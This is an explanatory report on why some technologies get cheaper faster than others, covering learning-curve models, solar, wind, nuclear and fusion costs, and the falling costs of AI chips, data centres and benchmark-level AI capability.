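In real designs, some components have many more links than others. Engineers can make a component cheaper by redesigning it or by redesigning another component that affects it. How fast it improves in the long run depends on whichever option involves the fewest linked components. The component for which this minimum number is highest improves most slowly. It eventually determines how fast the whole technology gets cheaper, because it makes up more and more of the remaining cost as the other components improve. The same arithmetic applied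 to Hirsch's machining and assembly departments.

McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components each. In one, four components tied for slowest to improve, and the easiest way to improve each of them involved two linked components. Cost fell steadily, by about 29% per doubling of attempts in the long run. In another, one component was the slowest, and the easiest way to improve it involved four linked components. Cost fell only 16% per doubling in the long run, and it fell in jumps, with long flat stretches until an attempt happened to improve that component. Two runs of the same design could look very different, so a single historical cost record for a technology of this kind may be a poor guide to the underlying trend.

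### What the model leaves out

The engineers in the model have no memory and no knowledge of science, whereas real engineers can rule out most bad ideas before trying them. The model's engineers also cannot change which components affect each other, although removing such dependencies is one of the main things a good designer does. The model also counts attempts, which nobody records, so researchers have to use cumulative production, research spending or time instead. Choosing among these revives the old dispute over Wright's law and Moore's law.

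The model also leaves out cost increases and a minimum cost, and these two omissions matter more for comparing solar panels with reactors. Cost can never rise in the model because engineers keep a change only if it saves money, and there are no wages, input prices or safety rules. The model can therefore explain why a complicated technology would improve slowly, but not why American nuclear plants became several times more expensive. Cost can also fall without limit, because the model assumes that some possible design always costs almost nothing. Real products have a minimum cost because they need materials, such as the silver in a solar cell.

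McNerney and colleagues proposed a test that compares the complexity of many technologies with their learning rates. Researchers could calculate complexity from design structure matrices, which are tables that engineers already make to record which parts of a product affect which others. The calculated complexity would depend on how finely the engineers divided the product, since a table of whole systems ("fuel system", "electrical system") gives a different result from a table of individual parts. Researchers would also have to assume that γ, which nobody can measure separately, averages out across technologies.

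### Design complexity and the need for customization

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and argued that design complexity and the need for customization explain most of the differences. The need for customization is how far each unit must be adapted to its site, its user or local rules. The review covered 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

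The first feature, which Schmidt explained in an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, is whether replacing one component would force changes in many others, and whether engineers would know what to change. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes. Longer blades on a wind turbine put more strain on everything else, and at some point the turbine falls apart.

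Malhotra illustrated customization by contrasting solar modules, which look much the same in India, Switzerland and the United States, with power plants that burn biomass. A biomass plant's design depends on its fuel, and straw in one region may behave quite differently from wood chips in another, so much of what engineers learn at one plant is useless at the next.

Costs can fall much further when builders learn from every plant, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose builders put up 100 plants, and the cost per plant falls by 20% each time the number they have learned from doubles. If they learn from all the plants, the last one costs 23% as much as the first. If the plants are split into ten groups of ten that can't learn from each other, the last plant in each group costs 48% as much as the first.

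Each feature has three levels, which makes a grid of nine squares, and Malhotra and Schmidt sort the squares into three types.

| Type | Position on the grid | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardized | Solar modules, LED lamps |
| 2 | Moderately complex, moderately customized, or both | Wind turbines, cars, rooftop solar systems |
| 3 | Highly complex, highly customized, or both | Nuclear plants, combined-cycle gas plants, biomass plants, insulation of existing buildings |

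Type 1 technologies should have the highest learning rates and type 3 the lowest. *A new warning for fusion's future economics*, published by Developments Today, reports historical rates from a later study that follow this order: 23% for solar modules, 12% for onshore wind and 2% for nuclear fission. The fission figure is higher than the negative rates other researchers have found, probably because it covers different countries and years, but fission would rank last either way.

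The amount of customization a technology needs can change over time. Early wind turbines came in many designs to suit different local winds. Manufacturers later settled on common platforms and now vary only details, such as blade coatings for deserts or cold climates.

### Granular and lumpy technologies

Size is easy to measure, unlike complexity and customization. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) calls a technology granular if it comes in many small, cheap units, and lumpy if it comes in few large, expensive ones. Most technologies are in between.

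Makers of small units get far more practice for the same total capacity. One gigawatt is a single large reactor or about 3.3 million 300-watt solar panels. A manufacturer that made that many panels, starting from one, would have doubled its cumulative output more than 21 times. Even at a learning rate of 10%, that would cut its costs by about 90%, while a reactor builder would have finished only its first plant.

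Granular technologies also tend to have higher learning rates per doubling. When Wilson and colleagues plotted the learning rates of energy technologies against unit size, size accounted for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.33).

Wilson and colleagues, like Healey, also removed the savings from building bigger units. Their "descaled" rates measure the fall in cost per doubling of the number of units rather than of total capacity. The R² was again 0.33, so the faster learning of small technologies doesn't seem to result from their units getting bigger. The evidence is thinner here, though. Judging by the significance levels, the first comparison used about 30 technologies and the second only about 15. Two lumpy technologies, nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulphur from coal smoke, had strongly negative rates and may account for much of the correlation in such a small sample.

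Wilson and colleagues found other differences that would help small technologies improve. Cheaper units wear out sooner (R² of 0.80), so customers replace them more often and manufacturers get more chances to sell a better version. In data on 350 power projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants tended to have worse cost overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones, which fits Flyvbjerg's argument about repeated units.

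Cheaper units also tend to have fewer parts (R² of 0.77), so it is hard to tell whether size or complexity slows learning. If McNerney and colleagues are right that only the links between parts matter, the number of parts is also the wrong measure of complexity.

### The four cases side by side

| | Solar modules | Transistors and chips | Nuclear plants | Large infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
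| **Unit size** | A few hundred watts | A chip that fits in a hand | About 1,000 megawatts | A whole dam, road or railway line |
| **Number built** | Over a billion a year | Many chips from each of millions of wafers a year | About 600 reactors in total | Few of any one design |
| **Where the work happens** | Factory | Factory | Mostly on site | Mostly on site |
| **Linked parts** | Few | Many, in a design that factories then copy | Many | Many in a dam or metro, fewer in a road |
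| **Customization** | Little | Many designs, but they share a manufacturing process | For each site and country | For nearly every project |
| **Stability of rules** | Subsidies and tariffs change, with little effect on the product | Few outside rules, and for years a shared industry roadmap | Unstable in America, stable in France | American residents gained more influence around 1970 |
| **Speed of feedback** | Fast, on a running production line | Fast for yield, two to three years for a new generation | Up to ten years | Years |

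The features mostly occur together. Small products are also mass-produced in factories to a standard design, and experiments on them give quick results. Four cases are too few to show which of these features makes costs fall, so the entries that break the pattern are the most informative.

Computer chips are an exception to the pattern that technologies with many interdependent parts get cheaper slowly. An advanced processor is about as intricate as anything people make, and designing one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the cost of transistors fell faster than that of solar modules. This is probably because a chip maker pays for the design once and then prints it millions of times, while the builders of a nuclear plant have to repeat much of the complex work at every site. If so, complexity is a serious obstacle to falling costs mainly when there are few copies to share the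 cost of dealing with it.

France breaks the pattern on rules, since its nuclear costs roughly doubled under stable regulation.

The speed of feedback may deserve more attention than it gets. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that a nuclear plant can take ten years to go from the first feasibility study to operation, so it can take that long to learn whether a new idea works. Schmidt notes that engineers in a factory can adjust one of hundreds of steps and soon see the result. In the model's terms, a solar manufacturer can make more attempts in a year than the nuclear industry makes in decades.

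### Did researchers choose the features afterwards?

Malhotra and Schmidt already knew that solar modules had become cheap and reactors had not when they rated the two technologies for their grid. Someone who knows the outcome can easily find a reason to call the technology that became cheap simple. Flyvbjerg's choice of modular project types had the same weakness. Malhotra and Schmidt partly concede this, since they ask other researchers to find systematic, replicable ways to rate technologies.

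A stone axe is about as simple and standardized as a product can be, so the grid would put it among the technologies whose costs fall fastest. Schmidt told Roberts that axes would not get much cheaper even if robots made them, because there are perhaps five steps to improve. He and his colleagues had since concluded that a technology also needs a fairly complex manufacturing process for its cost to fall quickly. This third condition is sensible and fits solar modules well, but they added it after seeing where the first two failed.

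Unit size is less open to this objection because anyone can look it up without knowing what happened to costs, but it is only a moderate predictor.

A fairer test would rate technologies before looking at their costs. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) partly does this. It projects the cost of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air by giving each component the learning rate of mature technologies with similar complexity and customization. The researchers first checked the method against past outcomes, although people rating a past technology may remember how its cost changed.

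### Wind turbines that grew larger

Onshore wind turbines became cheaper per kilowatt while growing to about 100 times their original size, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that costs fall faster for small units as more are built. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) separately estimated, for several kinds of power plant, how much cost falls when the number of units doubles and how much it falls when the size of a unit doubles.

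| Technology | Conventional learning rate | Fall in cost per doubling of units | Fall in cost per doubling of unit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 27% | 22% | Panel size assumed constant |
| Coal | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| Onshore wind | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Offshore wind | -7% | -28% | 48% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Nuclear, before 1967 | 21% | -12% | 43% |
| Nuclear, after 1967 | -15% | -17% | 0% |
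| Geothermal | -96% | -100% | 21% |

Onshore wind has become cheaper more because turbines grew than because more of them were built. Each doubling of turbine size lowered the cost per kilowatt by 14%, while each doubling of the number of turbines lowered it by only 5%. At 14% per doubling, a hundredfold increase in size would lower the cost by more than 60%. Making a technology lumpier can therefore cut costs, but only until its units reach a practical size limit. A forecaster who extrapolates the conventional learning rate of 9% will be too optimistic about turbines that can't grow any further. Increasing size too fast can also raise costs. Pratama and colleagues estimate that rapid increases in the size of coal plants added a 39% cost penalty, because builders had too little experience with plants of that size.

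Adjusted for size, the cost per kilowatt of offshore wind rose by 28% with each doubling of the number of turbines. The researchers attribute this mainly to developers using up the easy sites and moving to deeper water farther from land, so the increase does not necessarily mean that builders became worse at their work. Geothermal plants depend even more on local conditions and have the worst rates in the table, which supports Malhotra and Schmidt's emphasis on customization.

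The nuclear figures are harder to explain by design alone. Before 1967 nuclear power had a conventional learning rate of 21%, similar to that of solar modules. Much of that came from the move from small demonstration reactors to large plants, in the same early period that Koomey and colleagues considered irrelevant. A forecaster who extrapolated the curve in 1967 would have been badly wrong, though noticing the size and complexity of the plants would at least have made them more cautious.

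Pratama and colleagues also repeated their estimates for different periods. The savings from size were fairly stable, but the learning rates varied a lot, and for some technologies they switched between positive and negative. A feature that hardly changes between decades, such as how many parts of a plant depend on each other, cannot explain such a switch, but rules, sites and material prices can.

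### Chinese reactors and small products that stayed expensive

Chinese nuclear plants are as large and complex as American ones, but their cost halved and then stayed level. The features correctly predict no long decline like that of solar modules. They don't predict the halving, which came mostly from a switch to domestic suppliers, or that the same Chinese reactor costs twice as much in Pakistan. Supply chains, steady orders and experienced builders can apparently change the cost of a type 3 technology by a factor of two or more without making it simpler. The typology is therefore a better guide to how long a decline will last than to what a plant will cost in a given country.

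Some small products have not become cheaper, which is a problem for granularity as a predictor. Lumber is standardized and comes in small pieces, but most of its cost is raw material and there is little processing left to improve, so its cost is already close to a floor, which the McNerney model does not include. Bicycles and fridges, which Our World in Data lists as exceptions to Wright's law, are harder to explain, since factories make both in large numbers and in many steps. Buyers may have wanted better products rather than cheaper ones, as happened with coal plants and highways. The cumulative output of such mature products also rarely doubles, though this explains a slow decline in cost better than no decline. Small size and factory production seem to make rapid learning possible but do not guarantee it.

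### A forecast for fusion

Fusion power provides a test whose outcome nobody can know in advance, because no commercial plant exists. A 2026 study in Nature Energy estimated fusion's learning rate from its unit size, design complexity and need for customization. The researchers interviewed fusion experts from companies and public institutions to rate fusion on each feature, then compared it with technologies whose learning rates they knew.

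Developments Today reports that fusion plants would probably be very complex and as large as coal or fission plants. They might need more customization than solar modules but less than fission plants, partly because their safety rules could be simpler. The study concludes that their cost would fall much more slowly than that of solar modules or batteries. Its first author, Lingxi Tang, said in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* that the rates of cost decline assumed in earlier studies were far from a sensible range.

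After ten doublings, a technology with fission's 2% rate would still cost 82% of what it did at first. It would cost 28% with onshore wind's 12% rate, and 11% with the 20% rate that the study gives for lithium-ion batteries.

Fusion companies have rejected the findings. According to C3 News Mag's *Zap Energy*, Bob Mumgaard, who heads Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said the researchers had no connection with fusion and had never spoken to industry leaders. The second complaint seems to contradict the interviews, unless he meant only the heads of companies. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only two approaches, confining the fuel with magnets and compressing it with lasers. These receive most of the funding, but a smaller or simpler design could score differently.

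It will take a long time to find out whether fusion's learning rate is closer to 2% or 12%. Going from one plant to eight is three doublings, which would lower costs by 6% at the lower rate and 32% at the higher one. Two pairs of French reactors of the same design, finished in the same year, differed in cost by 46%, so even eight fusion plants might not be enough to tell those rates apart.

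## Are AI chips and data centres getting cheaper?

Judging by the record of other technologies, the chips in an AI data centre should get cheaper much faster than the site, which needs land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid.

### What an hour of AI computing costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that an American data centre whose computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $8.5 billion a year in total. The estimate assumes Nvidia racks that each hold 72 GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI computing. To compare purchases with running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly charge that covers wear and the cost of capital. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings, which last longer.

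*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes that the site holds 8,000 racks. At that size, each GPU costs about $1.70 an hour, whether or not anyone is using it.

| Part | Share of cost | Cents per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross margin on the GPUs | 42% | 70 |
| Memory inside the GPUs | 5% | 8 |
| Rest of the GPUs' production cost | 6% | 10 |
| Rest of the servers | 17% | 29 |
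| Networking between racks | 4% | 7 |
| Transformers, generators and backup power | 9% | 15 |
| Building, cooling and land | 10% | 16 |
| Electricity | 7% | 12 |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and water | 1% | 2 |

(The split is rough. It combines Epoch AI's model with its estimates of chip and construction costs, and takes the share of power equipment from figures by the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.)

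Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only 7%. How long the servers last matters far more. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of the annual cost per megawatt from $10.8 million to $8.5 million, and its estimate of the cost of building a gigawatt of data centre capacity from $44 billion to $38 billion. The estimates changed because Epoch AI revised its models, so they are not evidence that prices fell.

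### Performance per dollar

The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimates, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it calculated

Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

over 24 types of chip, in constant dollars. A chip that takes half of all spending therefore makes up half of the average, and a brilliant chip that hardly anyone buys makes almost no difference.

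| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 chips | Share on Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

(The shares and averages are derived from Epoch AI's quarterly data.)

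Until mid-2024 the average rose by only 6% a year, because most of the spending went to one Nvidia generation, the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The data cover so few generations that the trend depends on how it is calculated. Comparing the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

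Hardly any of the gain came from the same chip getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's price data, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 20% after inflation. Cumulative sales of the H100 and H200 doubled roughly six times over the same period, which implies a learning rate of about 4%, compared with the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. But these figures are based on prices, and Nvidia may have kept any savings in production costs as profit.

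A longer record gives a similar rate of improvement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia GPUs released since the mid-2000s. It reports that performance per dollar on 16-bit numbers grew by 41% a year, because performance rose by 62% a year while launch prices rose by 15%. The 41% estimate leaves out about a third of the models, because the researchers could not find their prices, and it counts the rest equally, regardless of how many Nvidia sold.

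Per dollar, the amount of data a GPU can move in and out of its memory each second grew much more slowly, by at most 8% a year. The 41% figure therefore greatly overstates the improvement for tasks that depend mainly on moving data.

### How lower precision inflates the estimates

Nvidia claims much faster progress. According to "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, AI performance per chip rose 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. The comparison is between a 2016 chip doing 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a 2024 chip doing 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

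Calculations with shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore accounts for a factor of four. The 2024 figure also assumes that half of the numbers in certain calculations are zeros, which the chip can skip, doubling the speed again. Without these two effects, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, before allowing for higher prices. Lower precision does save money when a model still works well with it, but little further gain is left because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

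Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. The correction doesn't quite work for the newest Blackwell chips, which run about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI appears to score these chips at 4 bits, because it gives them roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 chip, and the 8-bit figures would give about 120 times. Yet most training of frontier models uses 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database. Scoring the newest chips at 8 bits would cut the growth between the first and last quarters from about 40% a year to about 30%.

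### How much is Nvidia's margin?

The B200, a Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory costs $2,900, and packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory into one unit, costs $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000.

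On these figures, the stalled cost of transistors has little effect on the price of a GPU. If TSMC doubled what it charges for the processor, the GPU's price would need to rise by only about 3% to cover it. Manufacturers could also still lower costs with practice, by making fewer faulty packages. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, and when one is faulty, its processor and memory are lost too. Raising that share from 65% to 95% would cut the cost of those parts by about a third.

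Gross margin has to cover research and software, so not all of it is profit. Nvidia's actual margin is probably below 80%, since it sells most of these chips inside larger systems with lower margins. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 at more than 85%, so the margin may have narrowed slightly.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and pay manufacturing partners to make them. Google's TPU v6e chips, at the price Google pays for them, provide 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's newest chips did in late 2025. Most of that advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia sold its GB200 at the cost of making it, the chip would provide about five times as much performance per dollar as it does now, which is more than Google's chip provides. The comparison leaves out what Google spends on chip design.

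If competition forced Nvidia's gross margin down from 80% to 50%, the cost of a GPU-hour in the table would fall by about 31%. Bernstein expects a smaller effect. It estimates that custom chips with a 50% margin would let the same capital buy 19% more racks, making each rack 16% cheaper. Either fall could happen only once, like the saving from China's switch to domestic suppliers for its nuclear plants. It may already have begun, since shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

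### Memory prices since 2025

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Much of the increase came from putting more memory in each GPU. The B200 has 192 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100.

In 2026 memory became much more expensive. Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with another 20% expected in the fourth, according to reports that TrendForce collected for Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. TrendForce's own fourth-quarter forecast is lower, at 10% to 15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Prices rose because demand outgrew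 factory capacity, which also caused the polysilicon shortage of the 2000s.

TrendForce expects smaller increases in 2027, which would add between 8% and 31% over the year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) also gives TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. It works out at $24 to $44 per gigabyte, compared with $14 to $17 for the memory in the B200. HBM4 is faster, so the difference is not purely a price rise. But 192 gigabytes of it would cost between $4,600 and $8,400, and the upper figure is more than it costs to make a whole B200.

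Estimates of how much this matters for AI differ widely. Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so it does not show the effect. If the memory in a B200 tripled in price and Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost, the GPU would become about 18% more expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) suggests a far larger effect. It estimates that all types of memory make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. The 2027 forecast is hard to believe because, combined with TrendForce's prediction that total capital spending will grow by 50%, it implies that these companies will spend about 9% less on everything except memory in the middle of a construction boom.

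### The cost of building a megawatt

Data centre construction has become more expensive. *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Groww, puts the cost of the building and its power and cooling systems at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020. General inflation probably explains about half of this increase of nearly 7% a year. The newsletter is weak evidence for the trend, but its 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's $12 million and within the range of $10 million to $20 million that *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) reports for sites designed for AI.

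Some of the increase came from building a different product, as with highways and coal plants. Many racks of AI chips produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, which adds 7% to 10% to construction costs in Epoch AI's model.

But a megawatt now supports far more computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance per watt of the best GPU each year grew by 55% annually. At that rate, if construction costs per megawatt rise by 7% a year, the construction cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 31% a year. Similarly, each new chip factory cost more than the last while the cost per transistor fell. The saving would disappear if chips stopped becoming more efficient, because there is no evidence that the buildings themselves are getting cheaper.

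### Which parts repeat from site to site?

More than four fifths of the cost of a GPU-hour goes on factory-made equipment, including chips, servers, transformers and generators. Nvidia's racks arrive assembled, take up less than a square metre each and cost about $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

Companies also reuse designs for whole buildings. Epoch AI's researchers identified an Amazon data centre in satellite images of Mississippi because its buildings looked like ones they had already seen in Indiana. These data centres are much more standardized than New York metro stations.

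Other costs depend on location. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models construction costs by region and attributes the differences to the availability and reliability of power, water, cooling, network connections and land. Installation also needs skilled workers on site. Electricians in Abilene, Texas, have been leaving for data centre projects that pay at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). A data centre therefore resembles a wind farm more than a nuclear plant, because it has many identical machines but its site needs its own permits and cables.

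### Build times and the wait for power

Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chinese builders need five to six years to build a nuclear reactor that produces about as much power as such a data centre uses. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five data centres of this size were due in 2026, and that xAI was aiming to build the fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, in 12 months.

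The 2.1-year figure excludes much of the waiting. Epoch AI measures from when workers visibly clear land or begin construction to when the site can draw 1 gigawatt, which leaves out any time spent earlier on permits or on securing a grid connection. The sample also consists of the largest American projects, whose owners can pay to go faster, and some of the dates are forecasts.

Power equipment is scarce. An investment memo, Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), puts the wait for an electrical transformer at more than 160 weeks, longer than it takes to build the data centre. Transformers are only about 5% of the capital cost, but a site cannot run without one. Forecasts based on cost shares give little weight to such parts, even though a shortage of them can delay the whole data centre.

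Requests to connect to the grid are a poor measure of the shortage. Developers file speculative requests and ask for the same capacity in several places, so the queues overstate real demand, as the Center for Data Innovation (2026) points out in a paper that opposes restrictions on data centres. Even so, sites with power seem hard to find. Only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

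Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, often with gas turbines. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares the grid with gas plants and with solar panels and batteries, and finds that getting power sooner matters more than differences in the price of energy. On Epoch AI's figures, doubling the price of electricity would cost a gigawatt site about $0.6 billion a year, while leaving the finished site idle costs about $0.65 billion a month in capital charges alone. A developer who expects the delay can reduce this loss by buying the chips later.

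Local opposition also causes delays. In *Construction surges despite cost, power concerns* (Obando, 2026), a research director at the credit-rating firm Moody's says that resistance from municipalities and access to energy both put future projects at risk. American highways became more expensive to build after residents gained more influence over construction, and the same could happen to data centres.

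There is little evidence on how often AI data centres exceed their budgets. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, so its estimates cannot reveal an overrun. Its satellite images do show some delays. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

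## Why does the price of a given AI ability fall so quickly?

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which makes the same computation about a third cheaper each year. The price of a given AI ability has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could answer 75% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

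### Four different prices

Developers sell the use of language models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A model's list price is what its developer charges per million tokens, and it seldom changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that developers who keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private change the price of a given version in about 5% of months.

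The price per token at a fixed capability is tracked across different models, so it falls whenever a new model matches an older one for less money, even if nobody cuts a list price.

Customers mostly care about the cost of a completed task, which depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use, in the worst case 28 times more. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more overall, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. The same model can also use up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens on one attempt at a question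 as on another.

A customer's total bill is

number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose the price per token falls by 80%, each task takes four times as many tokens, and the customer runs twice as many tasks. The cost per task then falls by 20%, but the bill rises by 60%.

### Prices at a fixed test score

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a benchmark (a standard test). The table shows their data for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, which GPT-4 reached in 2023.

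| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

A line fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold, and nearly all of the fall came before June 2024. Across six benchmarks, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest rate appears to come from four models released within seven months of each other, which is weak evidence for a yearly rate.

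These are prices per token, so they don't account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. A later Epoch AI study, Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. It finds that this cost has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% per quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later.

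Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also counted tokens. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted

ln(cost) = b0 + b1 · ln(s / (1 - s)) + b2 · t

Here, s is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. The middle term reflects that high scores are harder to improve, so going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. At a constant score, cost falls by a factor of e^(-b2) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a customer who cares only about those two things would not choose it.

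The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers summarise these rates as 5-fold to 10-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was also about 5-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Any company can run these models and sell access to them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They treated the slower fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, and the rest of the overall fall as the effect of competition on margins. They then divided out the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that hardware costs 30% less each year. The remainder was "algorithmic" progress, which here means every technical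 improvement other than better hardware.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

(The factors multiply to give the total. The competition row is derived from the study's other estimates.)

The algorithmic factor of about 3 looks consistent across the two tests, but its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. It also applies only to the cheapest models at a given level of performance. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They suggest this is because many of the other models were built for different goals, such as speed.

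Customers who always want the best model have not benefited from these price falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and generated more text before answering. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores over time coincided with higher spending per question.

### Why price indexes fall more slowly

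*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much prices had fallen across the whole market, including models that are not the cheapest of their kind. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale. He then regressed the logarithm of price on capability, with a separate effect for each month to show how the price of a given capability changed. Flamm used the same kind of quality adjustment for Intel's processors.

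Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed the price of each model separately fell by only 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall came from customers getting more capable models at similar prices. Official price indexes for microprocessors missed a similar kind of improvement.

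Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index rose about 5%, though the margin of error is consistent with either a moderate fall or a larger rise.

Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted cost per task fell, but this is not good evidence that it didn't. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they cannot test that study's 13-fold figure.

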